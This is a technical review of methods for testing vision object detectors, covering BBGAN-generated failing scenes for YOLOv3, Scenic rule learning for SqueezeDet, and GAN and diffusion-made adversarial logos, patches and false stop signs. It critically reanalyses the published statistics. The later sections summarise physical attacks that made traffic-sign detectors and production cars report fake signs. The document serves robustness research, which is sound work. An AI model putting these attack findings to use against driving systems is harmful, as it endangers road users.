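BBGAN's spread is about a fifth of that of the Gaussian fitted to the same 100 settings. If all eight parameters shrank equally, the generator would cover roughly 1/200,000 of the Gaussian's volume. If the camera's azimuth range is a full circle, a spread of 0.119 is about 21 degrees. The generator has therefore learned one region of failures, or a few close together, and its AFR applies only there.

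Hamdi and colleagues used four checks for mode collapse. First, they compared generated settings with the nearest training examples, which rules out copying, but a generator that always produced the same new setting would also pass. Second, they plotted the generated camera and light positions on a sphere and judged the variety by eye. Third, they confirmed that the spread was not zero, which excludes only collapse to a single point. Fourth, they looked at the rendered pictures, but these can look varied even when the settings are identical, because the software picks one of about eight models for each picture. None of the checks measures how much of the failure set the generator covers.

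For a fairer comparison, the tester could shrink the fitted Gaussian around its centre until its spread matched BBGAN's 0.119, then measure the AFR again. If the AFR rose to about 75%, BBGAN's advantage would come from its narrower spread alone. The published results do not include this test.

The result for the mixture of 50 Gaussians also casts doubt on the training data. The mixture has one component for every two settings in the induced set, so its samples should mostly fall near settings that have already produced a failure. Yet with newly chosen models it did barely better than random sampling. The width of the components could explain part of this, but we'd also expect it if many settings entered the induced set because the software happened to pick a difficult model. BBGAN still found neighbourhoods with high failure rates in ten of the 12 classes, so the induced set must contain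 some information about which settings lead to failures.

The two methods that learned from the whole pool did surprisingly badly, since even a mediocre predictor of the score should beat random sampling. For benches, Gaussian process regression had an AFR of 15.6%, compared with 42.7% for random settings. BBGAN's lead over these two methods is therefore weak evidence of how it would compare with a well-tuned predictor.

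On the simulated driving tasks, simpler methods matched BBGAN and kept more variety. For driving between two points, Gaussian process regression and boosted BBGAN both reached an AFR of 100%, but the regression's spread was 0.700 and BBGAN's was 0.058. Boosted BBGAN did better on drone tracks with five anchor points, where its AFR was 92% and the regression's was 44%, but its spread of 0.003 means it produced practically one track. The driving system was sensitive to small changes in camera height and tilt and least sensitive to weather, probably because its developers had trained it in several kinds of weather with one fixed camera. The drone failed on tracks with sharp turns or gates very close together.

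### Views from above, reflections and colour

Hamdi and colleagues report that, for most objects, YOLOv3 tends to fail when the camera looks down from the front or rear. Failures are also more frequent when light strikes the surface at the angle of strongest reflection. The object's colour has little effect, although BBGAN tended to generate colours close to the background's.

The finding about views from above has some support despite the narrow generators, because each class had its own pool and its own GAN. But all 12 classes were shown in the same plaza. From above, the background is paving instead of buildings, so the background could be part of the cause. All the objects also had the same semi-metallic surface, which could exaggerate the effect of reflections.

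The group could have answered these questions more directly with its pool of 240,000 scored scenes than with the GAN. It could have reported YOLOv3's failure rate for each range of camera pitch, with the other seven parameters varying at random. Those rates would have shown how steep a view has to be before YOLOv3 fails, and whether a mid-height view from the side is safe.

The finding about colour applies to a single flat colour over the whole object. *Towards Automated Testing and Robustification by Semantic Adversarial Data Generation* uses a more flexible test, in which a trained image synthesiser changes an object's appearance but keeps its pose. Searching for difficult appearances this way lowered YOLOv3's AP by more than 20 points. So YOLOv3 can be insensitive to whether a car is red or blue and still depend heavily on how the car's surface looks.

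### From simple models to detailed ones

To find out whether the failures depended on a particular 3D model, the group trained BBGAN on one model at a time and tested the learned settings on another. They used a simple car and a simple motorbike with uniform surfaces, and a detailed car and two detailed motorbikes with full textures. In the first study, only the camera and light directions varied.

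| Learned on | Tested on | AFR on the original model | AFR on the new model | Random views of the new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple car | Detailed car | 96.4% | 0.0% | 26.0% |
| Detailed car | Simple car | 88.8% | 90.4% | 70.4% |
| Simple motorbike | Detailed motorbike 1 | 92.0% | 0.8% | 10.4% |
| Simple motorbike | Detailed motorbike 2 | 92.0% | 3.2% | 13.2% |
| Detailed motorbike 1 | Simple motorbike | 90.8% | 95.2% | 53.2% |
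| Detailed motorbike 2 | Simple motorbike | 16.8% | 64.8% | 53.2% |

Views learned on the simple car never made YOLOv3 fail on the detailed one, although a random view did so about a quarter of the time. A developer who trusted the simple model would have concentrated on views that are unusually safe for the detailed car. Views learned on the detailed car transferred well to the simple one, and the motorbikes show the same pattern. Hamdi and colleagues conclude that attacks learned on detailed models transfer better to simple ones than the reverse. That is the less useful direction, because testers would like to learn on simple models and apply the results to more realistic ones.

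Part of this asymmetry comes from the difference in failure rates. YOLOv3 fails on 70.4% of random views of the simple car and 26.0% of random views of the detailed one. Even if every view that caused a failure on the detailed car also caused one on the simple car, only 26.0/70.4 = 37% of the simple car's failures would carry over to the detailed car.

The measured 0.0% is still far too low. If the detailed car's generator sampled that car's failures fairly, its 90.4% success on the simple car would mean that YOLOv3 fails on both cars in about 0.904 × 26.0% = 23.5% of all views. A fair sample of the simple car's failures would then transfer 23.5/70.4 = 33% of the time. For the simple motorbike and the first detailed one, the same calculation predicts 19%, but the measured rate is 0.8%. In each pair, at least one generator must be sampling failures far from fairly. Narrow generators would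 have this effect, because a small cluster of views tends to transfer almost completely or hardly at all. The two cars may therefore share failing views despite the measured 0.0%.

BBGAN also largely failed on the second detailed motorbike, where its AFR of 16.8% was within sampling noise of the 13.2% for random views. On the first detailed motorbike, where failures were slightly rarer, its AFR was 90.8%. A user could not have predicted from the failure rate which run would succeed.

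Other evidence suggests that some poses are difficult for a wider range of networks. *Strike (with) a Pose* (2018) used a random search to collect 1,350 poses of each object that fooled Inception-v3, an image classifier. YOLOv3 failed on 75.5% of them. The two networks have different tasks and learned from different photographs, so this overlap is unlikely to be a quirk of one network. How much it exceeds chance depends on how often YOLOv3 fails on unselected poses. The simple car shows that this failure rate can be very high for rendered objects.

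### A pole in front of the object

In a second study, Hamdi and colleagues placed a pole that covered 15% of the picture between the camera and the object. BBGAN controlled the pole's sideways position and the camera's azimuth and pitch. The AFR on the original models ranged from 94.8% to 100%.

These failures transferred much better. Settings learned on the simple motorbike fooled YOLOv3 90.8% of the time on the first detailed motorbike and 94.0% on the second, compared with 37.2% and 39.6% for random settings. Settings learned on either detailed motorbike worked every time on the simple one. This is probably because the pole hides the same parts of any motorbike, whatever its surface looks like. Transfer between the cars was less consistent. Settings learned on the simple car had an AFR of 36.0% on the detailed car, hardly above the 32.4% for random settings, while those learned on the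 detailed car reached 77.2% on the simple one, compared with 58.0% for random settings.

The failure rates under random sampling also suggest that YOLOv3 fails on the simple and detailed models for different reasons. For the two detailed motorbikes, the rate was at least three times as high in the study with the pole as in the study without it. For the simple motorbike it barely changed, and for the simple car it fell from 70.4% without the pole to 58.0% with it. A pole should not make a car easier to recognise, but the direction of the light varied only in the study without the pole. Bad lighting on a uniform surface may therefore have caused many of the failures on the simple car. If so, those failures would be a poor guide to how YOLOv3 handles a real car, which has windows, lights and a number plate.

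### Photographs of toys

Hamdi and colleagues then tested the learned views outside the simulator. They lit a toy motorbike with an office spotlight and photographed it with a mobile phone. They drew the camera and light directions from BBGAN for some photographs and uniformly at random for others. YOLOv3 failed on 21% of the photographs that used BBGAN's directions and 4.3% of those that used random ones.

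Taken at face value, BBGAN's views were about five times as likely as random ones to cause a failure, but YOLOv3 still recognised the toy in 79% of the photographs taken from them. Its failure rate on random views of the toy was also lower than on any of the three virtual motorbikes, where it ranged from 10.4% to 53.2%. The rates measured in the plaza would therefore have overestimated failures even for a toy on a desk.

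The group reports these results as percentages without the number of photographs, which makes them hard to interpret. For example, one failure in 23 photographs is 4.3%, and five in 24 is 21%. With samples that small, a difference at least this large in BBGAN's favour would arise by chance about one time in ten even if the views made no difference. With ten times as many photographs, chance would be a very unlikely explanation. The group also does not say which of the three motorbike generators supplied the views. Two had an AFR above 90% in simulation, so if either was used, most of its effect disappeared in the photographs. The third had an AFR of only 16.8%, so its effect was already small in simulation.

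The group also photographed a toy car from an angle that had fooled YOLOv3 in simulation, and YOLOv3 gave the photograph the same wrong label as the rendered image. A matching error is better evidence of a shared cause than a low score, which can have many causes. But this is one chosen example, and a toy under a desk lamp differs from a full-size vehicle in its background, surface and optics. *Strike (with) a Pose* also reports that photographs of familiar objects from strange angles fooled Inception-v3, so unusual angles can cause errors outside simulators, at least for that classifier.

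### Do newer detectors fail in the same places?

No one appears to have published a rerun of BBGAN on a later YOLO. Hamdi and colleagues released their code with YOLOv3's weights. According to a 2025 record of the project, it was last changed in August 2021, and the driving and drone code was still listed as "coming soon". Anyone with the stored images could run YOLO26 on them and count how many of YOLOv3's failures remain, without creating new scenes or training a GAN.

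The closest evidence comes from tests with other aims. *3D Gaussian Splat Vulnerabilities* (2025) describes an attack on a car reconstructed from Blender images. YOLOv8 missed the car in 30 of the 110 views where it had its normal appearance, or 27%. This is close to YOLOv3's 26.0% on random views of the detailed car, but the models, viewpoints and scoring differ, so the match may be a coincidence. The result does show that a newer YOLO can miss a single rendered car fairly often. We can't tell from this test whether views from above are still difficult, because the attack disguised the car as road in those views.

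Leinberger (2026) tested the effect of camera angle more directly, in a study of image classification. The study rendered objects from ShapeNet, one of the two collections that supplied BBGAN's 3D models, and varied the viewpoint, material, light, background and fog separately. ResNet-50, an older network trained on labelled photographs, did much worse on the renders than on natural images. DINOv2 and DINOv3, newer networks that learn from unlabelled images, were affected much less, but they also had trouble with views from directly above. The weakness is therefore not limited to YOLOv3 or to networks of its age. However, the networks in this study do not locate objects, and because both studies used 3D models from ShapeNet, it is unclear how much of the difficulty comes from the renders.

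## Turning failing scenes into rules a person can read

BBGAN produces settings on which YOLOv3 fails, but someone still has to work out what those settings have in common. Hamdi and colleagues did this by looking at plotted viewpoints. In *A Programmatic and Semantic Approach to Explaining and Debugging*, Kim, Pasareanu and colleagues (2019) used rule-learning software instead. They ran SqueezeDet, a small detector for driving, on scenes from a video game and extracted short conditions under which the detector usually failed. They then generated new scenes that satisfied each rule and counted the failures again.

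### Scenes written as a program

The scenes come from Scenic, a programming language for defining probability distributions over scenes (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, *Scenic*, 2020). The word `Car` on its own line creates a car at a random point on a road, facing along it. `Car offset by (Range(-10, 10), Range(20, 40))` puts the car 20 to 40 metres ahead of the camera and up to 10 metres to either side. A `require` line adds a condition, such as a minimum distance between two cars. The software draws scenes at random and discards any that break a requirement. Scenic is still used to test whole driving systems, for example in *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark with 200 common scenarios and 27 near-accidents.

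A Scenic program defines a base distribution over scenes. Adding a rule to the program restricts the distribution to scenes that satisfy the rule, so anyone with the program can test the rule on newly generated scenes.

Kim and colleagues wrote four programs that generated scenes rendered in Grand Theft Auto V, each with the camera fixed at one spot on the game's map. The programs chose uniformly among 14 car models, 14 types of weather, car colours and times of day. The group had trained SqueezeDet on 10,000 other images from the game. For each program, they rendered 950 scenes for learning rules and another 950 for testing them.

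An image counted as correct if its F1 score was above 0.8. F1 combines precision and recall, and for one image it equals 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of cars found at an IoU above 0.5, FP the number of false or duplicate boxes and FN the number of cars missed. With this threshold, a single missed car or surplus box is enough to fail a scene with one car but not a scene with four. If the detector finds the only car but also draws a surplus box, F1 is 2/3 and the image fails. If it misses one of four cars and makes no other error, F1 is 6/7, or 0.86, and the image passes. The fourth program shows four cars, one of them cutting abruptly into the camera's lane, and SqueezeDet could miss that car completely and still pass.

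### Decision trees and anchors

A decision tree learns from a table with one row per scene, containing the scene's features and the label "correct" or "incorrect". The algorithm finds the question that best separates the labels, such as whether the nearest car is within 11 metres, then splits the table by the answer and repeats the search in each part. Each path from the top of the tree to a group of scenes labelled mostly "incorrect" is a rule for failure.

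To find an anchor, the algorithm starts from one scene, keeps some of its features fixed, redraws the others and checks how often the model's output stays the same. *Nothing Else Matters* (2016) calls this frequency the anchor's precision and looks for the shortest set of conditions that makes it high. The version described in *MAnchors* (2025) considers the rules that are precise enough and picks the one that applies to the most inputs.

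The anchor search needs many trial scenes, and Kim and colleagues judged that rendering each one would be too inefficient. They instead trained a random forest, a collection of decision trees, to predict from a scene's features whether SqueezeDet would fail on it, and searched for anchors on the forest. The search therefore measures how well a rule predicts the forest's output. Because the forest may be wrong about SqueezeDet, the group had to render new images to test the rules on the detector itself.

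Both methods treat SqueezeDet as a black box. In a white-box variant, Kim and colleagues also recorded which neurons in one of SqueezeDet's pooling layers were active for each image. A decision tree found one activation pattern typical of images the detector got right and another typical of failures. They divided the images in each category by whether they showed that category's pattern, then extracted rules for the smaller sets, hoping that images with the same pattern would have more in common. This produced the most precise rule for success in all four programs, but the best rule for failure in only one. Two of the eight white-box failure rules had failure rates slightly below those of the original programs, although they write that all four methods helped.

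### The precision and recall of a rule

For the first program, which places a single car on a traffic island, the best failure rule has three conditions:

- the car's model is Pranger, the game's park-ranger SUV
- the car is at most 8.84 metres from the camera
- the car's x coordinate on the game's map is at most −200.76

The camera is at x = −209.09, so any car within 8.84 metres has an x coordinate of at most −200.25. The third condition is therefore almost redundant, and the rule amounts to "a Pranger within nine metres".

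A rule's precision is the share of matching scenes on which the detector fails. Its recall is the share of all failures that match the rule. Precision corresponds to a generator's AFR, and recall corresponds to its coverage. The following invented counts for 1,000 scenes show how precision and recall can differ.

| Scene | Number | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Pranger, within 9 m | 20 | 17 |
| Another model, within 9 m | 230 | 138 |
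| Pranger, further away | 50 | 20 |
| Another model, further away | 700 | 175 |
| Total | 1,000 | 350 |

The rule "a Pranger within 9 m" has a precision of 17/20 = 85% but a recall of only 17/350 = 5%. Dropping the car model gives "any car within 9 m", which has a precision of 155/250 = 62% and a recall of 155/350 = 44%. A developer would choose the first rule to reproduce the failure reliably and the second to find more of the failures.

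We can also compute recall without a list of every failure:

recall = share of all scenes that match the rule × precision / P(fail)

In the example this gives 2% × 85% / 35%, which is again 5%.

### Four rules, before and after

Kim and colleagues added each failure rule to its program and rendered 500 new images. The table gives the best rule for each program. The last column, calculated from the formula above, gives an upper limit on each rule's recall if the features vary uniformly, as the group describes.

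| Scene | Rule for failure | Failure rate before | After | Recall at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One car on a traffic island | Pranger, close to the camera | 34.7% | 87.2% | 18% |
| One car partly hides another | nearest car within 11.3 m, after 7:30, any weather but "neutral" | 27.7% | 44.9% | no useful limit |
| Three cars merge, sun ahead | "neutral" weather, before 8:00, a limit on one car's heading and another's redness | 38.3% | 83.4% | 1% |
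| Four cars, one cutting in | three exact models and three colour ranges | 10.4% | 57.3% | 0.003% |

These increases are far larger than sampling noise, which is about two percentage points for 500 images. The rules describe conditions under which SqueezeDet fails much more often, but three of the four account for only a small part of its failures.

The fourth rule is so specific that only about one scene in 180,000 satisfies it. It requires a Patriot, a Ninef and a Baller in three particular positions, with three colour values in fixed ranges. The 950 training scenes are very unlikely to have contained more than one match, so the rule almost certainly describes a single failing scene. Some of its conditions must matter, because the failure rate rose more than fivefold, but others may be accidents of that scene. The group could have found out which conditions matter by removing one at a time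 and rendering again.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the failure rules had very low recall on the test scenes, sometimes zero, but report that the best failure rules cover between 69% and 96% of the original feature space. These figures can't be the share of scenes that match a rule, because the first rule alone excludes 13 of the 14 car models.

### What a rule can hide

Patterns in photographs are hard to interpret because conditions are correlated. Testing rules in a simulator avoids this problem. Scenic sets the features at random, so restricting them is close to a controlled experiment. If the failure rate rises from 34.7% to 87.2% under a restriction, the restriction caused the increase, at least at that location in the game.

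The experiment tests the rule as a whole, though, and a reader can easily blame the wrong condition. The second rule, which describes when SqueezeDet fails, and the rule for success in the same program both require a time after 7:30 and any weather but "neutral". They differ mainly in the distance to the nearest car, which is below 11.3 metres in one rule and above it in the other.

A learner is also limited to the features recorded. The success rules for the second and fourth programs each list eight acceptable models for the nearest car. The five models missing from both lists are a bus, a pickup and three SUVs, so the relevant feature may be size, which the group did not record. Large vehicles might be harder to recognise, or they might hide the cars behind them. The third rule has a similar problem. It includes the hours before 8:00, probably because the low sun shines into the camera,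 but "before 8:00" would not help on a road that faces west.

Sometimes no one controls the missing feature. In the second program, the game placed pedestrians near the camera on its own, and SqueezeDet often labelled them as cars. Kim and colleagues suspect this is why anchors did no better than decision trees for that program.

Both methods also have difficulty with relationships between objects, because they can combine conditions but each condition concerns only one column of the table. The group therefore had to add columns for the distance between the camera and the car and the difference between their headings. Without the distance column, a tree would have had to approximate distance with many limits on x and y coordinates.

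An earlier study, *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation* (Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018), shows why a description of failures needs a comparison with successes. The group collected 500 images on which SqueezeDet failed and looked for frequent combinations of scene features. One combination, a white car seen from behind on a forest road with the other cars facing the camera, appeared 13 times. They concluded that the model does not detect white cars driving away on forest roads. But that is 2.6% of the failures, and the combination might be just as common among the images that SqueezeDet handled correctly.

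*Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events in DNN-based safety-critical systems* (Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that generates images similar to the failing ones but that do not cause the network to fail. A rule learner then looks for simulator settings that separate the two groups. If blue-eyed drivers appear equally often in both, the rules leave out eye colour. The method starts from real failing images, so its rules describe problems that have occurred outside the simulator. The group tested it on networks that estimate head pose and locate facial landmarks, not on object detectors.

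### Does retraining on the rule's scenes help?

Kim and colleagues suggest using their rules for retraining but do not test this. Fremont and colleagues tested it with SqueezeDet and the same game, using a pattern they found by hand. They started from an image in which SqueezeDet detected a single nearby car as three. They varied the car's model, colour, position and background in turn, and identified closeness to the camera as one of the main causes. SqueezeDet found nearly every car in these variations, but its precision was often between 50% and 60% because it drew surplus boxes. The failures in the first of Kim and colleagues' programs may be similar, since a scene with one car fails if there is even one surplus box.

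Fremont and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training images with scenes of close cars. Precision on the general test set rose from 82.9% to 87.4%, while recall fell slightly, from 92.7% to 91.6%. When the replacement scenes also had to have a shallow viewing angle, precision rose only to 84.0%. Using cropped, flipped and blurred copies of the original failing image lowered it to 78.7%. The group doesn't report the spread between training runs, but the order makes sense because the detector learns about fewer kinds of scenes from narrower training data. The most specific rule may therefore be a poor choice for retraining.

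Dreossi and colleagues used their failure patterns to guide sampling and found 329 failures in 10,000 attempts, compared with 103 for uniform sampling. Retraining with 250 guided images raised precision on a mixed set of failures from 64% to 77%, about the same as retraining with 750 failures found at random. The original detector was at a disadvantage because the test set consisted of images it had failed on. Comparing the two retrained detectors is fairer, and suggests that the patterns reduced the number of images needed by two thirds. Fahmy and colleagues also report accuracy gains of up to 18 percentage points from retraining on scenes generated from their rules.

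### Describing failures in real photographs

Photographs don't come with a list of scene parameters, so recent methods use other models to describe them. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues, 2025) fixes a list of attributes in advance, such as a pedestrian's age, clothing colour and degree of occlusion. CLIP, a model that matches images to text, assigns the attributes, and the method then searches for combinations with high error rates.

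Wrong labels can make a weakness look smaller than it is. Suppose a detector misses 39% of occluded pedestrians and 9% of the others. If 70% of the pedestrians labelled "occluded" and 10% of those labelled "not occluded" are actually occluded, the observed miss rates for the two labelled groups are 30% and 12%. Gannamaneni and colleagues reverse this calculation to recover the true rates. The simple version assumes that the labeller's mistakes are unrelated to the detector's. Their own experiments show that this is not always true, because some pedestrians, such as distant ones in the dark, are difficult for both.

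*HiBug2* (2025) generates its own attributes for each object, such as "object visibility: fully visible", and searches for combinations linked to errors. In *GH-ESD* (2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues argue that such tags cannot express "a bicycle partly hidden by a person" or "a dumpster that looks like a truck". Their method uses a language model to propose descriptions like these and a vision-language model to score how well each object fits them. It keeps a description only if the detector's errors become more common as the fit improves.

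The researchers compared their 102 sentences with failure patterns that experts had identified for several detectors. Of the sentences, 74% were relevant to one of the patterns, and together they matched 90% of the patterns. The figures for *HiBug2*'s 3,666 tag combinations were 36% and 71%. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro both proposed the sentences and judged the matches. The researchers had also replaced the detectors' output with the correct answer for every object outside the experts' patterns. Real test sets contain many errors with no clear pattern, so finding the patterns there should be harder.

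Zhang and colleagues also tried to repair a detector. Fine-tuning Faster R-CNN on COCO's bicycle images raised its AP for bicycles from 27.2 to 28.6 points. Giving more weight to images that fitted "bicycle partially occluded by a person" raised it to 33.6. The gain on real photographs is large, but the second detector also used a different training method. Isolating the effect of the description would require a run with randomly chosen images.

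Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that these methods cannot find a failure that never occurs in the photographs they search. A developer who suspects such a failure could write a Scenic program to produce it. *David vs. Goliath* (2025) compares how well language models of different sizes write Scenic programs. With such a model, the developer could start from a sentence instead of code.

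## GANs that draw the image, and what realism costs them

BBGAN and the Scenic programs rearrange existing 3D models. A GAN that generates pixels can produce new objects, including ones that a detector should ignore. In *Synthesizing Unrestricted False Positive Adversarial Objects Using Generative Models*, Kotuliak, Schönborn and Dan (2020) used an existing GAN that generates company logos to search for logos that a traffic-sign detector would report as signs. Logos are common on cars, shops and billboards, so a detector on the road has to ignore many of them.

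### Searching the GAN's input

The logo GAN turns a list of random numbers, the latent input z, into a 64 × 64 pixel image. During training, each number came from the GAN's prior, a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). Kotuliak and colleagues kept the GAN's weights fixed and changed only z. They pasted the logo into a photograph, ran the detector, and used the gradients of both networks to adjust z step by step. Unlike BBGAN, the method therefore needs access to the detector's internals.

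The search has two competing aims:

loss = detection term + κ × normality term

The detection term falls as the detector becomes more confident that it sees the chosen kind of sign. The normality term rises when z stops looking like a draw from the prior, and κ sets the balance between the two terms. With κ = 0, the logos looked worse because the search had moved z to values that the GAN had almost never received in training, so it had not learned to draw logos from them.

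To compute the normality term, the software takes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of all the numbers in z and measures how far a normal distribution with those values is from the prior:

normality term = −log σ + (σ² + μ²)/2 − 1/2

The penalty is zero when μ = 0 and σ = 1. Doubling every number in a typical z gives σ = 2 and a penalty of 0.81. But the check is loose because it uses only μ and σ. If z has 100 numbers and the search sets one of them to 5 and leaves the rest typical, the penalty is only about 0.01, although any given number reaches 5 in about one random draw in 3.5 million. A low penalty can therefore keep the picture close to the GAN's usual style without making it a typical sample of the GAN's output.

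Kotuliak and colleagues call their logos indistinguishable from the GAN's ordinary ones, but they judged this by eye and did not ask other viewers. The normality term also does nothing to stop a logo from looking like a traffic sign. A red ring on a white background would be a plausible logo, and a person might mistake it for a traffic sign too.

### Success rates and printed logos

The group attacked three detectors trained to find prohibitory, mandatory and danger signs. Two were versions of Faster R-CNN with different backbones, and the third was SSD Mobilenet, which is faster but less accurate. The last column of the table gives the number of photographs of printed logos in which the targeted detector reported the intended sign with a confidence of at least 0.5.

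| Detector | mAP on real signs | Successful searches | Printed logos reported as signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-101 | 95.1 | 67% | 16 of 18 |
| Faster R-CNN, Inception v2 | 90.6 | 76% | 18 of 18 |
| SSD Mobilenet | 61.6 | 5% | 5 of 18 |

Searches against SSD succeeded least often, and the logos made for other detectors suggest that this reflects a weak search more than a strong detector. Searches against Inception v2 succeeded 76% of the time, and 28% of the logos made for it also fooled SSD. If those logos were typical, about 21% of searches against Inception v2 produced a logo that fooled SSD, four times the rate for searches against SSD itself. A looser confidence cut-off in the transfer test could explain part of this gap. The group also reports that its search against SSD stagnated until the procedure was changed, because SSD shrinks images before processing them.

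Transfer between the two versions of Faster R-CNN was higher, at 64% in one direction and 51% in the other. The published percentages are consistent with samples of 101, 57 and 28 logos, so their standard errors are about four to nine percentage points.

For the physical test, Kotuliak and colleagues printed nine logos, one for each combination of detector and sign category, 20 cm wide on ordinary paper. They photographed each from six positions. The logos made for Faster R-CNN nearly always worked, despite the printing and the changes of angle and distance. Inception v2 detected the logos made for SSD in 9 of 18 photographs, more often than SSD did.

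As a control, the group photographed two ordinary logos, and no detector reported either of them. Two logos are too few to show that ordinary logos are safe. Even if one logo in five caused a false detection, there would be a 64% chance that neither of the two did. A better control would draw thousands of latent inputs at random and count how many of the resulting logos the detectors report as signs. This would estimate P(fail) with the GAN's ordinary output as the base distribution. The 67% in the table does not estimate this, because it is the share of searches that succeeded, and each search had up to 2,000 steps to improve its logo. The resulting logos are therefore deliberate worst cases rather than a sample of what a camera would normally record.

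### Scoring objects that are not there

BBGAN's score, the highest confidence for the true class, cannot register this kind of error. A logo has no true class among the signs, and if the photograph also contains a real sign, a false one beside it leaves the score unchanged. For scenes without a sign, a tester could define

Q(x) = 1 − the highest confidence the detector gives to any sign

With ε = 0.3, a scene would then fail when the detector reports a sign with a confidence of 0.7 or more. Recall is undefined in such scenes because they contain no signs, so the number of false detections per image or per hour of driving is a more useful measure.

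The harm also depends on how long a false detection lasts. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) placed four kinds of generated false stop sign in a driving simulator. One kind made the simulated car stop in all ten trials, and the other three never did. They attribute this to the detector reporting those three only at short range, too late to affect the car. Counting false detections per image would include such brief errors that did not affect the driving.

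### Training a generator against the detector

Pavlitskaya, Codău and Zöllner (2022), in *Feasibility of Inconspicuous GAN-generated Adversarial Patches against Object Detection*, looked for the opposite error. They inserted small pictures, called patches, into photographs to make YOLOv3 miss nearby objects, and they wanted the patches to look like flowers. They tried both searching the latent input of a pretrained GAN and training the GAN and the patch together.

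During joint training, the discriminator's loss pushes the generator toward pictures that resemble the 1,385 flower photographs in the training set, while YOLOv3's loss pushes it toward any picture that removes boxes. When the group updated the generator twice per round, once for realism and once after computing YOLOv3's loss, the patches still looked like flowers but had a limited effect on nearby objects. With a single update, made after the patch had already changed, the patch suppressed more boxes, but the group writes that the generator "obviously does not learn the distribution" of the flower photographs. Both results come from one COCO photograph, so they illustrate the conflict but don't show how strong it usually is.

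An idealised version shows why the conflict arises. Let p(x) be the distribution of real flower pictures and ℓ(x) the detector's loss, which is low when patch x suppresses many boxes. Training looks for the generator distribution G that minimises

E[ℓ(x)] + λ · KL(G ‖ p)

where the average runs over pictures drawn from G, KL measures how far G is from p, and λ is the weight on realism. The solution is

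G(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(−ℓ(x)/λ)

This generator cannot match its training distribution unless ℓ is the same for every picture. Suppose 1% of flower pictures are very dark, and their loss is 0.5 lower than that of the others. At λ = 0.1, the generator increases the weight of each dark picture by a factor of e⁵ ≈ 148 relative to the others, so dark flowers make up 60% of the output. At λ = 0.05, they make up 99.6%.

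This ideal generator loses variety, but every picture it produces is still a plausible flower, because G is zero wherever p is zero. If ℓ is 0 for every failure and 1 for everything else, G approaches the failure distribution as λ shrinks. Real GANs can also lose realism, because the discriminator penalises only the faults it has learned to detect, while YOLOv3's gradient points towards whatever pattern removes boxes, whether or not it resembles a flower. The generator also uses the same weights for all its pictures, so a change that makes one patch more effective can make others worse.

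Freezing the generator preserves its ability to draw flowers but does not guarantee that it will draw one. In Pavlitskaya and colleagues' tests with frozen GANs, the patches grew darker as the search went on. A daisy from BigGAN, a large GAN trained on everyday photographs, turned completely black, yet YOLOv3 still missed a person beside it. The group describes no counterpart to Kotuliak and colleagues' normality term, so the search could probably move z far from the prior. Adding noise and random changes of brightness and contrast to the patch during the search restored the daisy.

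The group also trained single patches to work on many photographs and tested them on 45 images.

| Patch | mAP | AP for people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.8 | 80.3 |
| Plain black square | 4.2 | 55.2 |
| Optimised noise, no realism | 3.4 | 28.4 |
| Frozen BigGAN, two patches | 4.4 and 4.1 | 39.3 and 32.0 |
| Frozen DCGAN, a smaller GAN | 3.8 | 41.2 |
| Joint training | 3.9 | 46.0 |

All the patches lowered mAP sharply, but a plain black square lowered it nearly as much as any of them, so the scores for people are more informative. The noise patch lowered AP for people by 26.8 points more than the black square did, while the GAN patches lowered it by 9.2 to 23.2 points more. The difference between the noise patch and the GAN patches is only a rough measure of how much strength was lost by making patches realistic, because BigGAN's patches were twice as wide as DCGAN's during training, and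 because DCGAN's patch was no longer recognisable as a flower, so it had lost realism as well as strength.

### Diffusion models face the same trade

Text-to-image models can produce false detections without any search. In *Intriguing Properties of Diffusion Models*, Sato, Yue and colleagues (2023) asked three diffusion models for stop signs with the wrong shape, colour, text or pattern. When all four were wrong, five detectors reported a stop sign in 6% to 32% of the pictures on average, depending on the diffusion model. When only the text was wrong, the average for one diffusion model was 88%, while 7% of human viewers saw a stop sign. But only 65% of viewers saw one in real photographs, so some may have been judging whether the picture looked genuine.

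Sato and colleagues chose 11 printed pictures for their high confidence scores and tested them on a Tesla Model 3, which displayed a stop sign for 8 of them. They found that the effect was less robust at different distances. Ma and colleagues later pasted pictures made by the same method, but without the word "STOP", into COCO photographs at random sizes and angles. Eight detectors identified a stop sign in 15.3% of cases on average, and YOLO11 did so in 11.9%.

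Ma and colleagues' own method steers a diffusion model with a detector's signal, and its pictures succeeded 82.7% of the time in the same test. Two production cars displayed the false sign in 97% of passes. Of 121 viewers, 21% still saw a real sign in the pictures, and 41% thought the pictures likely to appear in daily life. Removing the detector's signal cut the success rate for stop signs to 0.9%. Removing the term that kept the pictures from resembling a sign left the rate at 88.6%, but the pictures often contained the word "STOP". The easiest way to make a detector report a stop sign is to draw one, so a search for false detections also has to keep the real object out of the picture. Kotuliak and colleagues have no term for this in their loss and rely on the GAN to draw only logos.

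The trade-off between realism and attack strength also appears when the aim is to hide objects from a detector. *Diffusion to Confusion* (2023) reports that patches generated with a diffusion model stopped looking natural when the search used no text prompt and the patches had to reach comparable attack strength.

Zarei, Jutras and colleagues (2025), in *AUTHENTICATION*, protected the car in a photograph from this pressure by keeping it unchanged while the diffusion model Stable Diffusion redrew its surroundings. They used a detector's loss to steer the drawing towards failure. Only 6.58% of the pictures made the detector fail, and without a rate for unsteered pictures we can't tell how much the steering helped. Of 81 pictures of cars that caused failures, 46 had a missed detection, 27 a false detection and 24 a wrong class; some had more than one of these errors. Trees and roadside signs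 were common causes of the false detections.

Zarei and colleagues argue that the failing pictures were not much less realistic than the rest, because both groups were about equally similar to the original photograph. But similarity to one photograph is a poor measure of realism, and some pictures contained unnatural text or objects. The check may also have been too small to detect a real difference. It used 76 pictures, and 6.58% corresponds to 5 out of 76, so there may have been only five failures.

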